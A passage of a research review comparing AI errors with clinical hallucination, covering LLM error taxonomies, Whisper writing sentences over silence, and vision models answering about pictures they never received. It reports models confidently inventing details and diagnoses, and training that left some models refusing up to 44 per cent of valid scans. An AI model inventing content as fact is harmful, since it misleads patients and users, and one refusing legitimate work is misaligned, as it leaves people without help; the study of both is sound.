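The labels pass the first test fairly well, at least when they are broad, but they are much less useful for identifying causes. A model might write that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1909 because it attached the second date to the wrong event, or because sampling drew an unlikely token. It might write "steel" because its training text contained that mistake, or because it had learned nothing on the point and "steel" was a plausible continuation. Bang and colleagues themselves say that faulty data and faults in the model can each produce both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists types and causes separately, which is probably wiser than trying to infer one from the other.

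Xu and colleagues do build a cause into one label. They define a "factual recall error" as a single wrong fact that results from the model's inability to recall or access knowledge. In one of their examples, a model says the footballer Lionel Messi now plays for Barcelona, which he left in 2021. If the model's training text was older than that, the model recalled it correctly, and Bang and colleagues wouldn't call the answer a hallucination. The recall errors in the *HAD* test set didn't come from poor recall either. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o make them by altering correct answers, so the annotators could only have been sorting them by how they looked.

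Maynez and colleagues offer some evidence that the two original types differ in cause. They suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor representation of the document, and extrinsic errors from a decoder that relies too little on it. One of their four programs could copy words from the document, which should help with the second problem but not the first. It made the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones, as their explanation would predict. But the programs also differed in other ways, and the differences in intrinsic errors were small enough to be due to chance. A proper test would compare a single program with and without the copying step.

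### Detectors and remedies

The classification is more useful for choosing a detector. A program can find a faithfulness error from the input and output alone, but it usually needs outside information to find a factuality error. Maynez and colleagues tried a classifier that estimates whether a summary follows from its article. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with raters' judgements of faithfulness, but at only 0.26 with their judgements of truth. When they used the classifier to choose among the four programs' summaries, 31.5 per cent of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for the best single program.

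Xu and colleagues gave their detector relevant passages from Wikipedia to test how outside information affects its performance. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Category | F1 without Wikipedia | F1 with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | 81 | 98 |
| Fictional attribution | 70 | 88 |
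| Inference error | 27 | 52 |
| Recall error | 36 | 38 |

The passages helped a great deal with three categories but hardly at all with recall errors. This is odd, because an encyclopedia should supply a single missing fact. The test included only 66 recall errors, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, "recall error" is the only label based on a cause, and it was no use for predicting which errors the passages would help catch.

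Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination and poor factuality need different remedies. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but that doesn't add to what it knows, whereas retrieval can supply the missing facts. On their Wikipedia questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined to answer 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 4 per cent. Llama was wrong in 27 per cent of the answers it attempted, against 45 per cent for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o answered 53 per cent of all the questions correctly, against Llama's 32 per cent.

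A fix for one type of error can produce the other. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a program that replaces unsupported names in a summary with names from the article. If the article doesn't contain the right name, the program may insert a wrong one, which turns an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one. An engineer who tracked only extrinsic errors would think the summary had improved.

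### What researchers mean by the word

The labels would be more useful if researchers agreed on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-related papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40 per cent treated any factual error as a hallucination, 35 per cent required the error to be confident or plausible, 21 per cent used the word for unfaithfulness to a source, and 4 per cent used it for inconsistency within a response.

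Only 23 per cent of the papers separated detecting hallucinations from estimating a model's uncertainty. The figure would be 27 per cent if it included four papers that made the distinction but defined hallucination as unfaithfulness or inconsistency. Both figures fall far short of what nearly all of the 24 authors in the accompanying survey said they wanted.

Definitions of hallucination can be as hard to sort as errors. *HalluLens* argues at length that a factual error is not a hallucination if it matches the training data, yet the audit lists the paper among those that count any factual error as one. None of the audit's four options quite fits the paper's definition.

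Kim and colleagues also asked the 24 authors what matters most in classifying hallucinations. Nineteen chose whether the model has the relevant knowledge, and 18 chose whether the error arises in the training data or while the model is running. Both concern the cause of an error, which labels based on the source text and the facts don't identify. The survey is small, but it suggests that many researchers would welcome a classification by cause, which the clinical terms seem to offer.

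### Comparison with the clinical terms

Intrinsic and extrinsic errors look at first like illusions and hallucinations in the clinical sense. When the model wrote that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1909, it misused a real date from its context, much as someone with an illusion misperceives a real object. "Steel" is more like a hallucination, because nothing in the source paragraph corresponds to it. Maynez and colleagues' version of the distinction fits this comparison better than Ji and colleagues' does, because clinicians separate illusion from hallucination by whether there was a stimulus, not by whether the patient's report contradicts it.

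The comparison fails for the iron sentence, because someone who reads the paragraph and adds that the tower is made of iron is remembering a fact, not hallucinating. "Extrinsic" covers facts the model learned correctly, falsehoods it learned from its training text and details it made up. In a person, a clinician would treat the first as normal memory, the second as an ordinary mistake and the third perhaps as confabulation. The comparison also doesn't help with a chatbot that has no source text, because it has nothing to misperceive.

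Neither scheme has a counterpart to delusion, because the labels don't record how consistently or confidently a model states an error. "Opened in 1909" is an intrinsic error whether the model writes it once in fifty attempts or every time. Researchers could record this without using a clinical term. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting errors, count a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but count a wrong answer with "I don't know" or other signs of doubt as a plain error. Two annotators applied this rule to answers from 17 models, with agreement (kappa) of 0.94 to 0.98.

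The clinical terms leave out much of what *HAD* covers. None of the four describes an answer in the wrong format, a paragraph that repeats itself or a summary that omits something important. The lack of a term for omissions is serious for someone checking summaries of medical records, because leaving out a patient's drug allergy can do as much harm as inventing one.

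## Speech recognisers that write sentences over silence

A speech recogniser's input, unlike a chatbot's, can be empty. If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is blank, but OpenAI's Whisper often writes sentences anyway. These sentences correspond to no speech at all, so if the clinical category of hallucination fits any model error, it should fit this one. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) think "confabulation" usually suits chatbots' falsehoods better, but they accept "hallucination" for speech recognisers because the error is a false reading of an input signal.

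### How silence becomes text

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with text that nobody had checked by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some silent, noisy or musical stretches came with arbitrary text, which taught the model to associate such audio with words. For instance, a video's subtitles might thank viewers while only music plays.

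When Whisper receives a silent clip, it pads the clip to 30 seconds and encodes it. The decoder then scores every possible first token, and the transcript stays blank only if it chooses the end-of-text marker straight away. The encoder's output strongly favours particular words when someone is speaking but none in silence, so the scores for a silent clip depend mostly on what transcripts usually look like, and transcripts usually contain words. Once the decoder has chosen "thanks", that word makes "for watching" likely, even though there is no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives this explanation and adds that the decoder is worst at stopping.

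As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech. The software discards the transcript if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the chosen tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37 per cent. According to Aparin and colleagues, invented text often gets through because its tokens have high probabilities and the no-speech estimate is too low. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) that the same decoder produces both the text and the probabilities used to decide whether to reject it.

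### How often it happens

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested Whisper on recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for transcripts that were longer than the actual speech and differed between the two runs, then checked these by hand. They found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter". The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same in both runs.

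Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 per cent of the affected transcripts as harmful. Some described killings or sexual assault, and others gave the speaker a made-up relative or illness. They also counted "Thank you for watching!" as harmful because it misrepresents who is speaking.

Invented text appeared in 1.7 per cent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of segments from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, since 41 per cent of the average aphasia segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15 per cent for other speakers. But pauses only partly explain the invented text. Among speakers with aphasia, the silent share was 42.4 per cent in segments with invented text and 40.6 per cent in the rest. In a statistical model that included both silence and word count, segments with more words were also more likely to have invented text, which wouldn't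 be expected if weak audio evidence were the only cause.

By December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Recognisers from five other companies invented none for the same segments, so Koenecke and colleagues thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the other companies, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed.

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 301,317 audio files without speech, which contained animal noises, machinery, weather, artificial noise or silence. The model wrote words or numbers for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35 per cent of these outputs. About one in 200 was "meow", and others included a credit to a subtitling community.

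Zolkepli tested the same model on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. It wrote words on 61.9 per cent of them and produced some output on all of them, counting a lone full stop as output. The first figure is rough, because a single clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. The type of recording makes a much larger difference to the results. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which the model repeated itself at length or wrote words where a separate program found no voice. About 55 per cent of clips from an unedited YouTube collection met either criterion, compared with only 0.4 per cent from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut down to the speech.

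### Expectation and evidence in people

This account of Whisper's decoder resembles the predictive-processing theory of clinical hallucinations, in which expectation outweighs the evidence of the senses. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, write the combination of expectation and evidence as

logit(percept) = logit(expectation) + logit(evidence)

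where each term in brackets is a probability p that the sound is really there, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose you are in a noisy subway station and the sound alone suggests a 20 per cent chance that someone called your name. If you had no expectation either way (50 per cent), the answer stays at 20 per cent. If you were meeting a friend and put the chance of a call at 90 per cent beforehand, it rises to 69 per cent. Counting the expectation twice, as a simple way of giving it too much weight, raises it to 95 per cent.

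In *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested the theory by giving people a new expectation. Participants listened for a faint tone in noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At first, a tone just loud enough to detect usually came with the checkerboard. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the researchers made the tone quieter or left it out more and more often. They called a report of an absent tone a conditioned hallucination. The psychologist Ellson had pioneered the method in the 1940s.

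The study compared four groups of 14 or 15 people: patients with psychosis who heard voices, patients with psychosis who didn't, people who heard voices daily but had no diagnosis, and people with neither. People in every group reported hearing tones that hadn't been played, but voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, did so more often and with more confidence. Brain areas that respond to real tones were more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none, which suggests that they were hearing something and not just guessing. Powers and colleagues also fitted a model with a parameter for how heavily people weight expectation against evidence, and this parameter was higher in voice-hearers.

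*Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in 92 healthy adults who listened to distorted words and to unintelligible sounds made from words. Those who reported more unusual perceptions in daily life were worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to say they had heard a word. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who reported more unusual perceptions relied more on their own wrong guesses and less on correct hints from the experimenter.

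The theory is still in dispute. Buck and colleagues complain that its proponents rarely say which brain circuit is at fault, and that researchers have tested it and its main rival, in which irrelevant stimuli seem significant, with different tasks, which makes the two hard to compare. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* also presents evidence for nearly the opposite view, that expectations are too weak and the brain fails to dampen its own inner speech. Evidence for such a failure is inconsistent, according to *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*.

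### How far the parallel goes

The strongest similarity is that learning supplies the content. Powers and colleagues' participants learned that a tone goes with a checkerboard, and Whisper seems to have learned that phrases such as "thanks for watching" go with stretches where nobody speaks. Each word Whisper invents then becomes part of the context for the next, which can make the errors worse. About 9 per cent of the invented transcripts in Barański and colleagues' main test contained a phrase repeated in a loop.

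It is less clear that Whisper's expectations override its evidence. If silence was often paired with "thank you" in the training data, silence is evidence for "thank you", and the model is doing what its training rewarded. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to different lengths and found that Whisper invented text for 12 per cent of ten-second clips but 62 per cent of thirty-second ones. Longer clips of noise contain no less speech than shorter ones, so weak evidence can't be the whole explanation.

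The parallel does not extend to experience, because Whisper computes probabilities and does not hear anything as a voice-hearer does. It also has no inner speech to mistake for someone else's. De Boer and colleagues compare the harmful content in Whisper's transcripts with the threats and insults that many patients hear. That comparison seems weak, because Koenecke and colleagues' 38 per cent includes polite sign-offs and made-up names, and the most common output in Barański and colleagues' test was "thank you".

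### Where the fault sits

Researchers can alter Whisper's parts one at a time, which nobody can do with a patient. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) studied the decoder's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The decoder of large-v3 has 32 layers, each with heads numbered 0 to 19. They switched off the heads with one number in every layer, repeated this for each number, and found that three numbers mattered most. With all three off, the share of street-noise clips that produced any output fell from 99.97 to 24.10 per cent, but errors on clear speech rose from 2.12 to 3.57 per cent of words. Switching off a fourth number raised both figures.

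Wang and colleagues then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of noise with blank transcripts. The rate of output on noise fell to 15.51 per cent, and the word error rate was almost unchanged at 2.19 per cent. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way nearly eliminated the invented text, but the model could no longer transcribe speech at all. They speak of three "crazy heads", but the fault is less localised than the phrase suggests. Each number refers to a separate head in each of 32 layers, which makes 96 heads, and heads that share a number have no special connection across layers.

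Aparin and colleagues found signs of the problem earlier, in the encoder. They trained a classifier to predict which clips without speech would produce text, using features that a sparse autoencoder found in the encoder's activations. Given one clip that produced text and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. They then steered ten features in each of two encoder layers, which cut the share of speechless clips with invented text from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent. Steering also made transcription slightly worse in English and much worse in Chinese, where errors on one test rose from about 11 to 66 per cent of characters, partly because the autoencoder hadn't been trained on Chinese speech.

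Zolkepli concludes that yet another part of the network, the feed-forward layers, is where Whisper learns to stop writing words when there is no speech. Zolkepli retrained the model with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that leave the original ones unchanged. Some versions had adapters only in the attention components, while others also had them in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. On real recordings without speech, the original model wrote words 99.9 per cent of the time, and versions with attention-only adapters did so 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Adding adapters to the feed-forward layers lowered the rate in all 15 matched comparisons, to between 24 and 81 per cent.

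This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who got a large improvement by training attention heads alone. But they trained only on noise, whereas Zolkepli's mix included a great deal of speech, and the test recordings also differed. A successful repair also doesn't show where a fault began, since changing one part of a system can stop an error that started in another. The sensible reading is that the encoder represents some speechless sounds in a way that prompts the decoder to write text, and the decoder then fails to stop. The decoder probably matters more. Wang and colleagues also tested an Nvidia recogniser that has no such text generator, and it wrote something on only 13.52 per cent of the street-noise clips, though its training data differed as well.

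### Quieter models and deleted speech

Whisper would invent nothing over silence if it never wrote anything, so a fair test must also include speech. Zolkepli compared three OpenAI models with two versions that a Malaysian group had retrained on Malay. The models that wrote less over noise also tended to recover fewer spoken phrases, with a correlation of +0.63 between the two measures. The model that wrote least produced words on 16.7 per cent of the room-tone clips, but it recovered only 41.1 per cent of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3. It also left out 58 per cent of clips of repeated speech.

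With only five models, a correlation of 0.63 could easily be due to chance. The two quiet models were also the two specialised in Malay. Since the spoken phrases were in 83 languages, that specialisation may explain some of their losses.

Zolkepli's next experiment is better evidence. It used 33 pairs of retrained models. Both models in each pair learned from ordinary speech and from noise, music and silence with blank transcripts. One also learned from 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. That model produced fewer invented words on real recordings in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32.

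| Measure | Original large-v3 | Best retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Room-tone clips with invented words | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Real speechless recordings with invented words | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word errors on clear English | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Character errors, average of 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The last two rows show that the trade-off eased but didn't go away. The test phrases also came from synthetic voices, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with those voices.

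Signal detection theory distinguishes a listener's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from noise) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a signal). Training a speech recogniser on silence alone mostly makes its criterion stricter, so it omits real speech as well as invented sentences. Training it on both silence and speech improves its sensitivity. Powers and colleagues found that voice-hearers had low sensitivity and a lax criterion, so a treatment that only made them more reluctant to report voices would leave their low sensitivity untreated.

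### Applying the three tests

Sorting ought to be easy here, because any text at all is wrong if nobody spoke. Even so, published rates depend on what researchers count. Three groups tested large-v3 on the same collection of 8,732 street sounds:

| Study | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Output that Whisper's safeguard lets through, because the no-speech probability is below 0.6 or the average log probability is above −1 | 95.98% |
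| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Output left after rejecting clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

The clinical boundary between illusion and hallucination is harder to apply. A jackhammer is a real stimulus, so someone who heard words in its noise might be having an illusion, and only words heard in silence strictly meet the definition of hallucination. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that Whisper turned a rooster's crow into "i'm the best", which looks like an illusion, and a jackhammer into "thank you", which has no obvious link to the sound. Barański and colleagues found some evidence that silence and other sounds produce different errors. When they added silence to recordings of speech, 68 per cent of the errors they detected included a stock phrase. When they added other sounds, only 22 per cent did, and most of the errors were loops.

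The category is useful for distinguishing errors by cause. Wang and colleagues' retraining removed more than four-fifths of the output on noise but barely changed the error rate on clear speech. Inventing words over noise therefore has at least partly different causes from mishearing spoken words, as when a recogniser turns "the sky" into "this guy". Nobody has yet shown in the same way whether inventing words over silence has different causes from inventing them over noise such as jackhammers.

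The category also predicts that if these errors occur because nobody is speaking, cutting out audio without voices should reduce them. Barański and colleagues mixed speech with new non-speech sounds and found loops or stock phrases in 21.3 per cent of Whisper's transcripts. A good voice detector reduced this to 0.2 per cent, and the word error rate fell from 105 to 8 per cent. (The rate can exceed 100 because invented words count as errors.) Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the transcripts instead brought the word error rate to 17 per cent, and using both methods brought it to 6.5.

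Lowering the temperature, which de Boer and colleagues also suggest, can't be the answer, because Barański and colleagues had already set it to zero. Other checks also depend on whether there was speech behind a word. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper that times each word accurately. On the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text, it produced nothing harmful but generated repetitive loops on ten. Its developers removed the loops by deleting any token shorter than a twentieth of a second. Voice detectors make mistakes, however. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a widely used one was right about only 61 per cent of environmental sounds, and every sound it mistakes for a voice still reaches Whisper.

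## Vision models that describe pictures they were never given

A picture can be missing from a model's input, just as speech can, when a user forgets to attach it or an upload fails. The model then receives only a question about it. To find out how models respond, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to birds, paintings and circuit diagrams, and sent them without pictures to leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average across the categories, the models answered confidently more than 60 per cent of the time. Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for an answer that describes a picture the model never received and shows no sign of doubt.

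Many answers were specific. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered kidney and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The 60 per cent figure covers slightly more than the definition does, because GPT-5, the judge, was told to check only whether an answer mentioned a missing picture or expressed doubt. A confident, general answer that described nothing visual would also count. The rate depends on the prompt's wording too. When Asadi and colleagues added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages until the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

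### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely stated that an image was attached. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This skew towards disease was observed in one model with one misleading prompt.

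In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave newer models nearly the same prompt but added the patient's age, sex and race. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that 18 per cent of about 11,700 responses contained an invented diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to the model with the skewed diagnoses, invented a diagnosis in no more than about 6 per cent of its responses to any version of the prompt. Vohra's prompt also required answers in a fixed format, so the two studies' rates aren't strictly comparable.

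Of the other two models, GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of scan and patient, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so for only six. But when the patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. It declined every time if the prompt left out the patient's details or said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". A similar change of wording made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. Vohra concludes that mirages are several related failures rather than a single one.

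The models had no scans to diagnose, but the diagnoses they invented roughly followed real patterns of disease. Melanoma is more common in older white people, and GPT-5.4 often diagnosed young Black patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans. The study therefore can't show whether the diagnoses came from prejudice in the training text or from a fair estimate of who gets which disease.

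### False premises and false details

Asadi and colleagues avoid the word "hallucination" because they reserve it for false details inside a valid "epistemic frame", meaning a correct understanding of the task and the material. A model that invents a citation for an essay, for example, has at least understood that the user wants an essay. In a mirage, the model treats a missing picture as present and bases the rest of its response on that false premise. Its final answer may still be correct, which they give as another reason to keep the terms separate.

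However, the premise that there is a picture usually comes from the user, who asks something like "What is the license plate number shown?" Models also accept false premises about the world. A model that describes the Hong Kong bookshop Bang and colleagues made up has accepted that the shop exists, yet they count its answer as a hallucination.

Mirages are distinctive because their premise concerns the model's own input. A model needs no outside knowledge to establish that no picture came with the question, whereas it would need information about every bookshop in Hong Kong to be sure that the bookshop doesn't exist. This is a good reason to treat mirages as a separate problem, but it doesn't yet show that they have a separate cause.

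There are also cases in between, such as an all-black picture or an X-ray of the wrong patient. If a model is given the wrong patient's X-ray and describes a fracture that isn't there, it has both added a false detail to a real picture and accepted a false premise about whose picture it is. Models differ in which of these inputs they handle worst. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models and found that they declined when evidence was absent but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which produced mirages for 74 per cent of black pictures, 38 per cent of wrong pictures from the same field and 24 per cent of unrelated ones.

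### Test scores without pictures

Models can score well on visual tests even when their answers are mirages. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy.

This ratio needs comparing with chance. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 70 per cent with the images could keep 71 per cent of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The ratio is also an average, and models differ widely. On 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 per cent with images and 43.9 per cent without, so it kept about two-thirds of its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.8 to 37.9 per cent and kept about half. Asadi and colleagues say that every model's score without pictures exceeded what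 the pictures added, but in Gemini's figures, which come from a later step of their study, the pictures added 39.9 points, slightly more than the 37.9 it scored without them.

Still, both models scored far above the 20 per cent expected from chance. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a larger test, ran 28 models on 1,116 science questions. Their combined accuracy was 35.5 per cent with images and 21.0 per cent without, and only 9.2 per cent of the answers given without an image included a note that it was missing.

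The questions evidently contain many clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations as if it had examined the X-rays, although it cannot process images. A detailed visual description is therefore no evidence that a model has formed anything like an inner picture.

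### Mirages and guesses

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions without pictures in two ways. In one, they didn't mention that the picture was missing. In the other, they told the model that the picture had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give a reason. The model was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. On the test that covers 30 subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

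They take this as a sign that the model has two modes. In the guessing mode, they suggest, it reasons cautiously from the question, while in the mirage mode it behaves as though there were a picture and picks up hidden patterns it otherwise misses. They acknowledge that they are inferring this mechanism.

Neither version included a picture, so the result does show that GPT-5.1 used clues in the text under one prompt but not under the other. Test designers often ask a model to guess to find questions that don't need the picture, and this method will miss some of them.

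The comparison is weaker evidence for a separate mechanism. The extra instruction told the model that the picture was missing, but it also invited a guess and asked for a reason. Either of those might lower accuracy by itself. A better comparison would tell the model that the picture is missing and ask for the most accurate answer possible. Small changes in wording can also shift scores. Without pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the test.

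### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked in models' activations for a less obvious kind of mirage, in which the model has the picture but answers as it would have without it. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response with the picture removed, and not mirage-like if the model instead said it needed a picture. To stop probes from just learning the topic, they reworded each question four times and paired oppositely labelled responses to the same question.

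Simple probes on these pairs were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45 to 67 per cent of the time. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the picture reached 71 to 97 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the picture, and those probes used activations from that same run.

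Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that the model can answer either from patterns in the text or from a "spurious image" it builds internally. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on radiology questions, nearly all of which a person couldn't answer without the scan. But when they trained probes only on questions of that kind from the other two tests, accuracy didn't improve. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and didn't test it with steering or any other intervention.

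### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

Ordinary software can detect that no picture is attached and stop the request. A black or unrelated picture is harder to detect. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a detector that uses a separate image model to measure how well parts of the picture match the question. They tested 14 vision models on questions paired with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture from the same field, and a wrong picture from another field.

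The models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3 to 75.0 per cent. The highest possible rate was 75.0 per cent, because only three-quarters of the inputs were invalid. Even the model with the lowest rate answered about 76 per cent of the questions it should have declined. The detector's matching score alone cut the rate to 7.5 per cent. A version that also used the vision model's own assessment of the picture lowered it to between 5.9 and 7.2 per cent.

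Ahmed and colleagues tried to fix the model instead. They argue that mirages follow from how engineers train vision models. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, and this penalty is called the loss. If A is the answer, V the picture and Q the question, then

loss of the best model that ignores the picture − loss of the best model that uses it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. If the answer to some type of question is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, a picture that determines the answer adds about 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for evenly split answers. So when answers are predictable from the questions, training does little to make a model use the picture.

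Training also seldom includes questions with a missing or wrong picture, so the loss never corrects what the model does with them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it then answers as if averaging over the pictures that usually go with such a question:

p(a | q, no picture) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) p(v | q)

This would explain the skew towards disease, because people tend to photograph a mole when something looks wrong with it. It could also explain why a patient's age and race change the diagnosis. It doesn't explain why Claude switched from diagnosing melanoma to refusing when "lesion" replaced "mole", since the two words presumably appear with similar pictures.

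Their remedy is to show the model each training question four times, once with the right picture and three times with a black or wrong one, when it should decline to answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of this training.

| Training examples | Mirages, black picture | Mirages, wrong picture from same field | Mirages, unrelated picture | Valid pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
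| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

More training of the ordinary kind made mirages nearly universal, as the theory predicts. Adding black pictures cured only the response to black pictures.

The full method first teaches the model to match pictures to questions. Across 15 training runs on ten models, it reduced the mirage rate on invalid inputs from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. But the models also refused valid pictures. In four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point, refusals of valid pictures rose from 3 per cent to between 4 and 25 per cent. In one run, InternVL3-8B refused 44 per cent of valid pictures, and its accuracy fell from 53 to 36 per cent. A hospital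 might well prefer a model that sometimes asks for the scan again, but is unlikely to want one that refuses almost half of valid scans.

The training also helps to settle whether mirages differ in kind from false details. It cut mirages from 38 to 5 per cent on a separate collection of questions, but accuracy on a benchmark of misleading questions about pictures that are present hardly changed, going from 56.2 to 56.7 per cent. Asadi and colleagues therefore seem to be right that the two types of error are at least partly distinct. But the training also worked when the model was given a real picture that had nothing to do with the question, so the boundary between the two is slightly different from the one they drew.

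### Comparison with Anton syndrome

Anton syndrome, a neurological condition, looks much like a mirage. People with the syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, usually from a stroke, but they deny their blindness or are unaware of it. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that they may confabulate as though they could still see. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and invented descriptions of her surroundings.

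Patients with this kind of blindness don't always deny it. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* reports on a 57-year-old man whose first strokes left him able to perceive only light. He acknowledged his blindness then, but developed Anton syndrome after another stroke five years later. Nobody knows why patients deny their blindness, according to *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, which favours the theory that damaged nerve fibres have disconnected parts of the brain from one another.

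To resemble these patients, a model would have to lack the information that the picture is missing, or fail to use it. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine models black pictures in place of the originals. In every model, a probe could tell from the activations whether the picture was black, with at least 99 per cent accuracy, yet the rate of invented answers ranged from 1 to 99 per cent across the models. A lack of information therefore can't explain the invented answers, although a black picture is easy to tell from a photograph and the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

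In 28 per cent of cases, the black picture made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable and also changed the model's other word probabilities, but the model still committed to an answer. Human raters looked at 25 of these answers and found no hint of a problem in 20. An earlier version of the paper reported 76 per cent instead of 28 because it counted many outright refusals as invented answers. The two newest models, from the Qwen3-VL series, refused 93 and 98 per cent of the time. None of the models is damaged, and they describe pictures well when they get them. This limits the comparison one could draw between the invented answers and the disconnection theory, in which information is present in one place but has no effect in another.

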